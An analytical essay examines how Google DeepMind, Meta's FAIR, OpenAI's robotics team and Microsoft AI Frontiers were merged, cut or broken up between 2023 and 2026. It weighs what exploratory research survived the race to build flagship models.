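Nearly all the details about Brin, the delay and the staff meeting come from one Reuters investigation, which drew on seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development. 智东西 and 财联社 repeat its findings without independently confirming them. Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about Brin's involvement, the changes to DeepMind's structure or the staff's concerns.

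### What the merger delivered

Google merged the labs just after OpenAI released GPT-4. At the time, Google's chatbot, Bard, was widely considered worse than ChatGPT. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Google reported that the largest of them beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, but customers could not use that version until February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's release.

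Google then caught up, though how soon depends on the measure. On LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place in August 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in March 2025. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that combines many harder tests into one index, did not rank a Google model first until November 2025, 31 months after the merger, when Gemini 3 Pro scored three points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

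Google soon lost the lead to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Through the summer of 2026 it released only smaller "Flash" models, which 肖圆 judged to be behind even the leading Chinese models of the time. Comparing a small model with a rival's flagship is a little unfair, but Google had no new flagship. Its executives maintained that the company was still at the frontier in some areas, such as video generation.

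Google released Gemini 4 models in October and November, but work on them began before the August overhaul. Kavukcuoglu was already leading Gemini 4's development when Google announced the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), and Hassabis praised the model's progress in a farewell note. Kavukcuoglu had also supervised both the model that took the lead in November 2025 and the one that missed its dates in 2026, so a change in who ran Gemini can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

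The 2023 merger probably did more for Gemini. It gave one program the people and chips that two had been using, and Google went from clearly behind its rivals to briefly ahead of them. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which each concentrated on one main family of models, and two half-sized programs probably wouldn't have managed it. Still, Brain and DeepMind were both strong at language models before 2023, and the alarm over ChatGPT would have brought them more money and urgency even without the merger.

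The record looks less impressive given Google's computing power. Smith cites a 2023 estimate by the semiconductor publication SemiAnalysis that Google would have five times OpenAI's computing power by the end of that year and 20 times a year later. If compute explains most of the differences between leading models, as Mertens and colleagues found, Google should have taken the lead much sooner and kept it.

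One possible reason it didn't is that the estimate covers all of Google's computing power, and Gemini's researchers can use only some of it. The merger ended the competition for chips between the two labs, but researchers still compete for them with Google's consumer products and cloud customers. Executives in the cloud division had been in conflict with DeepMind over the supply, and one person told Cai that they expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. 智东西 reports that Pichai promised in July 2026 to keep expanding Google's infrastructure to relieve the shortage.

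### Which exploratory research continued

Cai writes that under Hassabis, Google DeepMind pursued a wider range of AI research than its rivals while also building Gemini. The lab's published work supports this, at least until late 2025.

| Line of research | Main dates | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World models | Genie, February 2024; Genie 2, December 2024; Genie 3, August 2025 | First results came after the merger |
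| Automated discovery of algorithms | AlphaTensor, October 2022; FunSearch, December 2023; AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Continued, and came to use Gemini |
| Alternative architectures | Griffin, February 2024; Titans, December 2024; Gemini Diffusion, May 2025; Nested Learning, November 2025 | Continued, partly in Google Research |
| Mathematical proof | AlphaGeometry, January 2024; AlphaProof, July 2024; Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | Continued, and moved towards Gemini |
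| DeepMind's Edmonton office | Closed January 2023 | Stopped before the merger |
| Separate language models | Chinchilla, March 2022; PaLM 2, May 2023 | Stopped in favor of Gemini |
| AlphaFold team | News of its end, July 2026 | Stopped as a team |

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. The first Genie could turn a single picture into a simple two-dimensional game. Genie 3 generates a three-dimensional scene from a written description, which a user can explore for a few minutes before it loses consistency. Google hopes to train robots and other AI agents in such scenes. When the work began, no important product depended on it and its success was far from certain, so it is a clear case of exploratory research that grew after the merger.

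AlphaEvolve shows how exploratory research can benefit from close ties to a flagship model program. Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds further changes on the best ones. It found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method. It also sped up an operation Google uses to train Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. A separate lab would have needed its own strong language model to do this, and its discoveries might have taken longer to reach Gemini.

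Research on alternative architectures is a harder test of the merger because it could lead Google to replace the basic design of its flagship model. A transformer compares each new word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Griffin, from Google DeepMind, replaces many of those comparisons with a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it processes the text. Gemini Diffusion generates a whole block of text at once and refines it in steps, instead of generating one word at a time. Researchers at Google kept looking for different designs, and Google let them publish some of what they found.

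Gemini 3 was still a transformer in November 2025, and one of Gemini's leaders said in 2026 that the team was not yet pursuing models with a less rigid structure. The alternatives may not be good enough yet, or nobody may have tested them at a large enough scale. Two of the more radical proposals, Titans and Nested Learning, concern models that keep learning while people use them. Both came from Google Research, which Google left outside the merger. They show that some of the company's exploratory work did not depend on Google DeepMind, but two papers are too few to prove that working outside the Gemini program helped.

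In mathematics, Google's general model overtook its specialist systems within about a year. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They worked largely in formal languages that a computer can check, and people had to translate the problems first. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English. This was a success for pooling research around one model, but it also gives managers a reason to ask whether the next Gemini will make each specialist project unnecessary.

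The AlphaFold team is the only prominent research team in the table that Google ended after the merger, and that happened more than three years later. DeepMind's office in Edmonton, Canada, which specialized in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with rewards), closed three months before the merger, so the merger can't have been the direct cause. Ending the separate language models was the purpose of the merger. Endings are harder to count than successes, however, because companies rarely announce that they've stopped trying something. A project that two people abandoned in 2024 for lack of compute, for example, would not appear in the table.

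### Lost freedom and new focus

By late 2023 some researchers already doubted that their work would last. One former research scientist told Smith they left partly because it was unclear whether the lab's "fundamental research programmes" would survive the demand for more commercial impact. Google had not cancelled this person's project, but doubt about the future of such research contributed to their departure, as Manso's model would predict.

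Jayakumar described low morale among people in frontier research, who felt that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority". But Jayakumar thought that Google was right to change, that it had never moved faster, and that it would have been more worrying if the lab had still put most of its effort into open-ended research. This account is useful because Jayakumar accepted the researchers' description of what they had lost and disagreed only about whether the loss was worthwhile.

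Others left for nearly the opposite reason. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French AI company Mistral, found DeepMind "not innovative enough". Another founder complained to Smith that a large listed company worries too much about releasing anything imperfect. Closer ties to products would make the first group unhappier, but might have persuaded some of the second to stay. Some of the unhappiness came before the merger. Alba and Love mention a Bloomberg report, published the day before Pichai announced the merger, that the rush to release AI products had demoralized some Google workers.

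Google's replies have been general. In 2023 its spokesperson told Smith that the lab's work reached billions of people through Google's products and produced "industry-leading breakthroughs in science and research". That was true, but it did not address whether researchers could still choose their own problems. The promise in August 2026 that daily work would stay the same addressed this more directly, though according to 肖圆, Pichai had written the day before that the lab would concentrate on areas where it still had to improve.

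The fears of 2023 came true more slowly than some of those who left had expected. Three people told Reuters that some teams under Dean and Vinyals, two of Gemini's technical leaders, had kept a high degree of autonomy and could work on projects with no direct connection to training Gemini. So the two leaders made room for independent research within Google's main model program for at least some of the three years after the merger.

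That protection seems to have depended on the two leaders. When Dean and Vinyals left in August 2026 to start a company, Google did not immediately tell their teams what would happen to them or their projects, 智东西 reports. Some employees feared that work with little bearing on near-term models and products would now get less support. Nobody had announced a cut, and Kavukcuoglu, who once ran exploratory research at DeepMind, may well keep the projects. But he was also responsible for releasing the next Gemini on time, and the researchers no longer had a senior leader of their own to argue for them.

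## Meta: how the FAIR lab lost staff and computing power

At Google, some research outside Gemini came to depend on two leaders willing to protect it. Meta's FAIR lab kept its name and a separate staff, though its place in the company changed four times between 2022 and 2025. In those years, as it competed with Meta's product teams, FAIR lost control of the language model it had built, and many of its best-known researchers left. Former employees say it also lost out on compute.

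### A lab with no product to deliver

Zuckerberg and LeCun gave FAIR the mission of advancing AI "through open research for the benefit of all". Its researchers published their papers and often released their code and trained models. LeCun described Meta before ChatGPT as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche", according to Windows Central. William Falcon, who did some of his PhD research at FAIR in 2019, told Goldman that people there could work like professors, but with a lot more compute and much better pay.

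The lab began in California, New York and London, opened a Paris office in 2015, and later added smaller ones in Seattle, Pittsburgh, Tel Aviv and Montreal. By April 2025 it had about 1,000 employees. Meta used some of its research in products, for example to tag friends in photos and to help find extremist posts and hate speech. But FAIR had no duty to supply ideas to product teams, which had no duty to use them. This gave researchers a great deal of freedom, but it probably also meant that few product managers would defend the lab if its budget came under pressure.

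### How Llama left FAIR

FAIR was still part of Reality Labs, the virtual reality division, when ChatGPT changed Meta's priorities. In February 2023, the month FAIR released the first Llama, Zuckerberg set up GenAI, a separate generative AI product group run by Ahmad Al-Dahle.

The fight over compute that reportedly drove away many of Llama's authors was between two research teams, not between FAIR and this product group. Goldman, citing The Information, writes that the Llama researchers were competing with a team at Meta working on a rival model, which the company ultimately abandoned. Two of the researchers who left founded the French company Mistral, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple. So Meta was already losing some of its best people over scarce compute when research teams still built its language models. Pooling is supposed to prevent such duplication, and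 Meta did soon settle on one language-model team, but it chose one in GenAI.

That team, under the Meta vice president Manohar Paluri, took over after FAIR finished Llama 2 in July 2023. A former FAIR leader called the January 2024 merger with GenAI a "blow". Meta explained the merger much as Google had, saying the two teams could coordinate better and make decisions faster. Former employees told Goldman that the company then steadily moved resources from open-ended research to product work.

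Losing Llama probably weakened FAIR more than the change on the organization chart did. Llama was the one project at the lab that Zuckerberg urgently needed. Without it, FAIR had to justify its requests for compute with research that might prove useful years later, while GenAI could cite its next release.

At least eight top researchers left FAIR in the year to April 2025. Joelle Pineau, the head of the lab, announced her departure that month, a few days before GenAI released Llama 4. She told Goldman that support for exploratory research at Meta remained strong and that it was simply the right time for her to leave. LeCun, who took over temporarily, called it "a new beginning" and argued that having a separate product group let FAIR return to long-term work. Meta's statement, however, tied that research to products. It said the research would "ultimately allow us to build our best products"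 and named the chief product officer, Chris Cox, among the people looking for Pineau's successor. They chose Rob Fergus, who came from Google DeepMind.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Llama 4 was a disappointment. An experimental version briefly took second place on LMArena, but it was not the model Meta had released to the public. By October 2025 the Llama 4 models ranked in the 80s and 90s there for text, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025). LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's account of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization", which had taken Llama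 from FAIR less than two years earlier.

Zuckerberg then looked outside the company. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes a podcast in which Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang recalled a phone call in April 2025. Two days after the call, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first two principles were that Meta needed very good people rather than a lot of people, and that it should be willing to start from scratch. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired Wang as chief AI officer, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to a memo that Fortune obtained, the organization included FAIR, the other existing teams, and a new lab for the next generation of models.

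By mid-August, Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from other companies for the new lab, including more than 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to a Wall Street Journal count in Glover (2025), *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. Several had pay packages worth more than $100 million.

That month Wang divided Meta Superintelligence Labs into four units.

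| Unit | Leader | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Train and scale Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with LeCun as chief scientist | Do long-term research and supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Put the models and other research into Meta's consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Provide data centers, processors and related software |

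FAIR officially kept its long-term mission, but both its leaders now reported to Wang, who also ran TBD Lab. Anyone at FAIR who wanted more processors for an idea that would not help the next model had to persuade Wang, who was responsible for building that model. Wang also imposed a hiring freeze, and Glover notes that it covered internal transfers unless Wang personally approved them. So FAIR couldn't easily replace the people it was losing.

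Wang also broke up AGI Foundations, the team Meta had set up in May to continue work on Llama, and sent its members to the product, infrastructure and FAIR units, so FAIR may have grown a little that month. Glover points out that Wang's memo did not mention TBD Lab as a destination, which suggests that Meta wanted a new team for its main model more than it wanted to strengthen research.

Capital Brief, citing The Information, counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. Such frequent changes made long-term work hard to plan. Researchers on a project that needed a year of steady support would have had to keep explaining it to new managers. Work outside exploratory research suffered too. Meta reportedly abandoned Behemoth, its largest Llama model, after disappointing tests.

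Some analysts thought Meta's priorities made sense. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group, who liked Meta's prospects partly because its business does not depend much on research. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising, so it can profit from AI that keeps people on Instagram for longer, even if FAIR discovers nothing. For the same reason, if cutting exploratory research hurt Meta's sales at all, the effect would take years to appear.

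### The October 2025 cuts

Wang announced the cut of about 600 jobs in a memo on October 22, 2025. It affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, while TBD Lab continued to hire. Buntz reports that just under 3,000 people remained in Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the cut eliminated roughly one job in six. He gives no separate figure for FAIR, but if the cut had been spread evenly across the division, FAIR would have lost about 170 of its roughly 1,000 employees.

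Wang's main argument was that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The argument has some merit. The number of possible pairs of colleagues grows roughly with the square of the headcount, so going from 3,600 people to 3,000 removes about 30% of the pairs. Wang also wrote that each remaining person would have more scope and impact.

These reasons explain why Meta wanted fewer people, but not why it cut these people in particular. Cuts at TBD Lab would also have reduced the number of conversations. Wang had told Zuckerberg in April, before joining Meta, that the company needed fewer people, so the cuts may reflect his general view of how to run a lab more than any judgment of FAIR's research.

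Easing competition for computing power is a more plausible motive for the cuts than saving on salaries. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that the AI unit was "bloated" and that FAIR and the product-oriented teams were competing for computing resources. Having fewer projects would reduce that competition. But Buntz relays this account from CNBC's unnamed sources, and the parts of Wang's memo that Buntz quotes do not mention compute. Saving on salaries was probably not the main reason, because even if each job cost Meta $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the cuts would save $600 million, less than 1% of the company's $72.2 billion in capital spending in 2025.

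### LeCun's world models

The project LeCun cared about most is the best test of what happened to long-term research at FAIR. He wanted machines to learn how the physical world behaves mainly by watching it, as young animals do, and then use that knowledge to plan. In 2022 he proposed a design for this, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

A language model learns by predicting the next word. LeCun argued that the equivalent for video, predicting every pixel of the next frame, wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA model instead predicts only a compact summary of the picture, while Google's Genie models generate all of it.

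During training, researchers hide part of an image or video. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x into a list of numbers that should capture what matters in it. A second network, the predictor P, uses that list to guess the numbers for the hidden part y. A copy of the encoder, E′, works out what those numbers actually are, and training reduces the difference between the two:

|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

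If the encoder gave the same numbers for every image, the prediction would always be perfect and the model would have learned nothing. The copy helps prevent this because training does not adjust it directly, and it only follows the encoder slowly.

FAIR applied the method to still images with I-JEPA in 2023 and to video with V-JEPA in February 2024. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. FAIR's researchers then trained an extra predictor on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict the effect of a movement. Given a picture of the goal, the system compares many possible series of movements, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement, and plans again. According to AI Engineer, robot arms could pick up and place objects this way without any training on the particular task. Meta reported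 success rates of 65 to 80% with unfamiliar objects in new places, though the system was still far from understanding the world as an animal does.

Meta has not published how much compute it gave the project, but it did publish figures for some single training runs. The main I-JEPA model took 16 processors less than 72 hours, or under 1,200 processor-hours. The largest of the first Llama models, from the same lab and the same year, took about a million processor-hours on the same type of processor. These figures show that this line of research could begin with very little compute, so Meta could keep it going at a small scale even when it was short of processors. They don't show that the world-model researchers wanted more compute than they got, because they leave out earlier experiments and Meta presented I-JEPA's low compute use as an advantage.

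Papers on the method also kept appearing after the reorganizations. LeJEPA, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University published in November 2025, replaces some of the techniques that keep the encoder from producing the same output for every input. VL-JEPA, which connects the method to language, followed in December. Researchers had probably done much of this work before the October cuts, since a paper usually takes months to finish.

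The time horizon was the larger difficulty. LeCun had said that world models might take about a decade to mature, according to Fortune. Shortly after leaving, he told the Financial Times that early versions should be ready within a year and full-scale systems a few years after that. Founders have good reason to be optimistic about their own startups, and even this shorter estimate spans several generations of flagship models. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, was warning Wang that the next model "has to work" or the financial results would be very bad. Someone under that pressure would find it hard to give much compute to a project that might take ten years, even if it had a good chance of success.

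LeCun left at the end of 2025 to build world models at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Reporting to Wang was one source of friction. According to The Decoder, LeCun said of Wang that "there's no experience with research" and that nobody tells "a researcher like me what to do". The disagreement over language models was probably more serious. LeCun believed some people at Meta would have liked him to stop calling language models a "dead end".

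### FAIR in late 2026

FAIR still exists, and Fergus leads its longer-term research, according to AI Engineer. Its current size is harder to establish because the figure of 1,000 employees dates from April 2025, before FAIR received people from AGI Foundations and then lost others in October. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Meta cut another 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved 7,000 people to different work. Some of these people may have come from FAIR.

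The lab also competes with many others for the attention of its boss, Wang. An organization chart in Mann and Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs* lists nearly 30 people who reported directly to him in January 2026.

Meta has continued to release the open vision research that FAIR is known for. DINOv3, from August 2025, learns to analyze images without human labels, and SAM 3, from November 2025, finds and outlines objects that a user describes in a few words. Outside Meta, the fashion app Alta Daily has used Segment Anything, the model family that includes SAM 3, to separate clothes from their backgrounds in more than 20 million images. *Reimagining Independence*, a Meta blog post from July 2026, describes how researchers at the University of Pittsburgh use SAM and DINO in assistive robots. Both families began before Meta Superintelligence Labs existed, so the new versions are better evidence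 that FAIR can continue existing projects than that it can still start new ones.

Meta now also uses the term "AI research" for work outside FAIR. In June 2026 the company hired Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, as a vice president of AI research. But Song reported to Friedman, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, and came with colleagues from Virtue AI, a startup Song had co-founded. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*, writes that the startup's founders were to stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols, which is a different job from running FAIR.

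The arrangement lasted about four months. On October 2, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup, and that a spokesperson blamed clashing work styles. 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*, names Song among the June recruits but does not list who lost their jobs.

Meta's current flagship models, the Muse family, came from TBD Lab. Meta released the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) notes that, unlike Llama, it was a closed model that outsiders could not download. 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) credits Muse Spark and its image and video counterparts to a team under Jiahui Yu, one of the researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model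 that the company calls frontier-class.

Wang promised in 2025 that FAIR's research would go straight into TBD Lab's training runs. That may have happened, since a company can use a training method without outsiders hearing about it. But the new recruits have received the public credit for Muse, and it is hard to identify any part of the models that came from FAIR.

TBD Lab has had trouble keeping people too. Yu announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to start a company, and Ruoming Pang, another of the original recruits, had already gone. Andrew Tulloch, who had reportedly turned down a $1.5 billion offer before eventually joining, stayed only until Meta had launched Muse, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). All three had worked close to Meta's top priority and presumably had far more compute than anyone at FAIR, so departures from FAIR are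 not by themselves good evidence that the lab was short of resources.

### Starved, or rightly cut?

Many former employees believe that Meta starved FAIR of resources in favor of the generative AI teams. Meta's decisions fit this account. It gave Llama to another group, put FAIR under the head of FAIR's main internal rival, and exempted that rival from the October cuts. LeCun also complained that although FAIR had produced many new ideas, the product teams chose things that were "essentially safe and proven".

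This is strong evidence that FAIR was a low priority, but much weaker evidence that it had too little compute to do good work. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investments in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025. If Meta's total compute doubled while FAIR's share halved, FAIR would have as much as before. Goldman also spoke to only seven former Meta employees, and the dates given for some of them are all from 2023 or earlier, before FAIR and GenAI joined the same group. V-JEPA 2, which used far more video than its predecessor, came out well over a year after that change.

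The opposing view is that FAIR had done too little for Meta's models and deserved to shrink. Erik Meijer, a former Meta researcher whose team was laid off in 2022, told Goldman that it would be "great if FAIR disappears". Meijer thinks companies should work on research closely with their product teams and give money to universities if they want fundamental research. Glover likewise says FAIR always operated more like an independent academic lab than a closely integrated part of Meta. By 2025 its chief scientist was also saying publicly that the technology Meta was betting on would not lead to superintelligence, so it would have been odd for Wang to give FAIR's research first claim on the processors.

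FAIR built the first two Llama models, which brought Meta back into competition with OpenAI and Google. GenAI, a product group, built Llama 4 more than a year after Meta had put it and FAIR together to improve coordination. If poor results justified cuts, they justified cutting GenAI at least as much as FAIR. Muse Wonder is better evidence for Wang's approach, because Meta produced it within 16 months of hiring him and with a smaller organization. But Meta had also nearly doubled its capital spending and recruited dozens of leading researchers, so we can't tell how much cutting FAIR contributed to the model.

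Both sides are partly right, but I would put more weight than either does on the transfer of Llama to GenAI, which left FAIR mainly with work that could not help the next release. Two years later, managers could accurately say that FAIR contributed little to Meta's main models, but this was because Meta had given that work to GenAI. The case for the cuts therefore depends mostly on whether FAIR's remaining research was worth its cost, and for world models nobody will know that for years.

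A former FAIR researcher quoted by Goldman didn't expect the lab to disappear. The researcher said the industry was cycling between exploration and exploitation. It was now in a period of exploitation, but exploration would return "very soon", and companies were keeping their research teams to be ready for it. Meta has kept FAIR, so it could still turn out that way. But Meta has already lost the scientist who had argued longest for a different approach, and if world models succeed, it may have to buy or copy research it once had in its own lab.

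## Breaking up specialist teams: AlphaFold, OpenAI robotics and Microsoft AI Frontiers

Meta kept FAIR as a lab even after taking away its best-known project. In 2026 Google and OpenAI broke up specialist teams altogether, and Microsoft moved a research lab of about 50 people into its much larger model-building division. Google and OpenAI argued that general-purpose models had become so capable that it no longer made sense to build a team around a single problem, an argument Meta had not used against FAIR. The strength of that argument varies a lot between proteins, robots and the design of language models.

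### AlphaFold: a team that had met its goal

In 2018 DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, a program to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acids, the small molecules that link up in a chain to form it. Researchers had worked on this problem since the 1970s. Finding a single shape by experiment could take months or years, while AlphaFold needed minutes or hours. In 2020 its second version easily won CASP, a contest in which programs predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. A third version, in 2024, also predicted how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

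The Financial Times traced the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper and revealed in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had disbanded the team. Google DeepMind had reassigned most of them over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of those who had worked there full-time had left the company, according to the findings relayed in 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). Earlier in 2026 John Jumper and Jonas Adler had joined Code Strike, a group Google formed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. By the end of June both were leaving Google, along with a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel. An unnamed employee said all three were core members of the company and that their departure had shaken people there.

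Code Strike is the clearest sign that the flagship model program was taking specialists for its own needs. Google assigned a Nobel laureate in chemistry to work on coding, where Gemini trailed its rivals. The other moves fit this explanation less well, because enzyme design and genomics are close to AlphaFold's own subject and nuclear fusion has no obvious use in a chatbot. Randolph also reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that, according to a DeepMind spokesperson, many of the moves were more than a year old. So the team was probably shrinking well before Google needed people for Code Strike.

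Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads Google DeepMind's AI for Science team, said the lab had spent nine years picking big scientific challenges and building each project around one clear goal. He said it would now concentrate on systems that use Gemini to help scientists do research and eventually automate parts of the process. One example is AI Co-Scientist, a research system made of several Gemini agents.

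Under Kohli's plan, an agent can run AlphaFold as a tool, much as a biologist does, and then suggest an experiment based on the result, so Gemini doesn't have to predict protein structures itself. This could make AlphaFold more useful without improving the model itself. Whether the lab still needed a protein team therefore depends on how much of the structure prediction problem was still unsolved.

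John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. He told Randolph that the break-up was "not surprising". In his view, DeepMind chose the problem because success would be easy to judge, and once the lab had succeeded, the natural question was what to do next. On this account, the team would probably have ended eventually even without chatbots.

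Moult also said that a "whole string" of related problems remains open. Many proteins are parts of larger molecular machines and switch between several shapes as they work. Researchers still struggle to predict these changing shapes and how other molecules will bind to them. These predictions matter for medicine because a drug has to bind to a shape the protein takes in the body.

These problems are also harder to turn into a project with a clear endpoint. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of structures that laboratories had built up over decades, and no archive of comparable size exists for proteins in motion. A team working on these problems would have been doing exploratory research again, with no guarantee of another success, and Google broke up one of the groups best prepared to try.

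Randolph reports that AlphaFold's database of more than 200 million predictions and its prediction server are still available, and outside researchers are carrying on the work. Isomorphic Labs is also building on it, but a drug company has good reasons to keep its best models private. The most likely loss is therefore a free, public successor to AlphaFold from the lab that made the original. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than if the field had stopped making progress.

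### OpenAI robotics, closed twice

OpenAI had a robotics team in its early years. The team's best-known result, from 2019, was a robot hand that learned in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube. The hand succeeded about 60% of the time with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% with the hardest ones.

OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later said that there was too little data from robots and that other methods were a more efficient path to AGI (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). Text was far more plentiful, and OpenAI increasingly focused on the large language models that led to ChatGPT.

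In 2024 OpenAI set up a new robotics team and announced a partnership with Figure, a startup that makes humanoid robots. Figure pulled out in February 2025 to develop its own AI. OpenAI then worked on its own humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show in public in 2027.

In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed to Shao that it had broken up this second team as well. The researchers, who develop the robot's "brain", joined the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff moved to a division that reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so the two groups no longer share a robotics boss. The decision seems to have come quickly, because OpenAI had already registered a booth at that month's main academic conference on robot learning, but Shao found the booth empty.

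A spokesperson said the move was meant to speed up robotics. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers had expected to build on models like Sora, its video generator, since a model that makes realistic videos needs some implicit representation of how objects move. Since then, the spokesperson said, general-purpose models including GPT-6 Astra had proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganization as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" but as one more application of a general model, like legal or coding tools.

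Money may also have been a reason. Altman told the company in 2025 to give up "side quests", and OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter while preparing for a possible stock market listing. It also dropped Sora to free compute for its core products, so the robotics researchers lost the kind of model they had planned to build on. This makes the official explanation harder to assess, because general models may have been their best remaining option, whether or not a successor to Sora would have controlled robots better.

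OpenAI's handling of its hardware work should help distinguish between these explanations. If the company thinks it has found a faster route to useful robots, it should keep paying for machines and for people to test them. If it mainly wanted to save money, the hardware work will probably shrink too, and the 2027 demonstration will slip.

### Can GPT-6 Astra control a robot?

One of the two main ways for a language model to control a robot is to choose a series of simple actions based on camera images, such as moving the gripper to a certain point and closing it. Ordinary control software then turns each action into signals for the motors. This method uses what the model has already learned about objects and instructions, and may need no robot data at all. But a large model can take seconds to respond, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass.

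The alternative is to train the model on recordings of robots so that it produces the movements itself. This works better for quick or delicate tasks, but it needs robot data, which was scarce in 2020. Even a company that starts from a general model still needs robotics specialists who know how to collect that data.

Shao reports that researchers have seen surprisingly good performance after connecting GPT-6 Astra to robots, but says only that it performs "some robotic tasks". That is impressive for a model that OpenAI didn't build for robots, but it doesn't yet show that the model can replace a robotics team. That would depend on which tasks it can do, how often it succeeds, and how a specialist model does on the same tasks.

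Specialists still seemed to be adding a lot in March 2025, when Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini 2.0 with extra robotics training succeeded two to three times as often at controlling a robot as the ordinary version. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the gap may have closed since then, or it may now appear on harder tasks, such as folding clothes or plugging in a cable.

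A fair test would give both kinds of model the same robot, the same tasks and the same amount of help from engineers. It would also need more attempts than robot demonstrations usually include. With 20 attempts per model, the results would mostly reflect luck. Researchers would need roughly 300 per model to distinguish reliably between success rates of 70% and 80%.

If general models turn out to control robots well, OpenAI's decision in 2020 will look wise, because six years of work on language models would have done more for its robots than six more years with the robot hand. But the company evidently didn't think in 2024 that language models were enough, since it hired a new robotics team. It has now changed its mind twice about whether robotics needs specialists, so it could easily do so again. This time it says the same people will continue the research inside larger groups, which should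 make the decision easier to reverse, at least until they leave or move to other work.

### Microsoft AI Frontiers

AI Frontiers, a lab within Microsoft Research, was only loosely a specialist team. It was founded in October 2023, according to its web page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024). In July 2026 the page listed AI agents as the lab's main subject. The lab wanted agents that could learn during long tasks, behave reliably and work alongside people. Its projects included AutoGen, which coordinates several agents; Fara, which operates a computer for its user; and the small Phi language models.

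A few of its researchers in New York, including John Langford, worked on the language models themselves. They developed a new training objective, an improved optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns) and a modified transformer. Such methods are of little use outside a large model, so Microsoft had good reason to move these researchers closer to its main models.

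In early September 2026 the lab joined Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models. Langford accepted that combining the two groups could make sense, because each was ahead in some areas. But the division's leaders had come from Inflection, an AI startup, and he described their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Most of the effort in such a group goes into obtaining and improving data, which was very different from his team's work. He also saw "plenty of evidence" that the new division didn't really want his team.

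He could not get anyone there to use his research, or even consider it seriously. He talked to people at Microsoft Research about going back, but thought his work would have even less chance of reaching a product from there. He also felt the lab had broken its basic promise to researchers, which was that good work would lead to good things. AI Frontiers had done good work, in his view, and Microsoft had moved it without its consent. This is close to the problem in Manso's model, where researchers take fewer risks once they stop believing their employer's promises. Moving one group could therefore affect groups that stayed in place.

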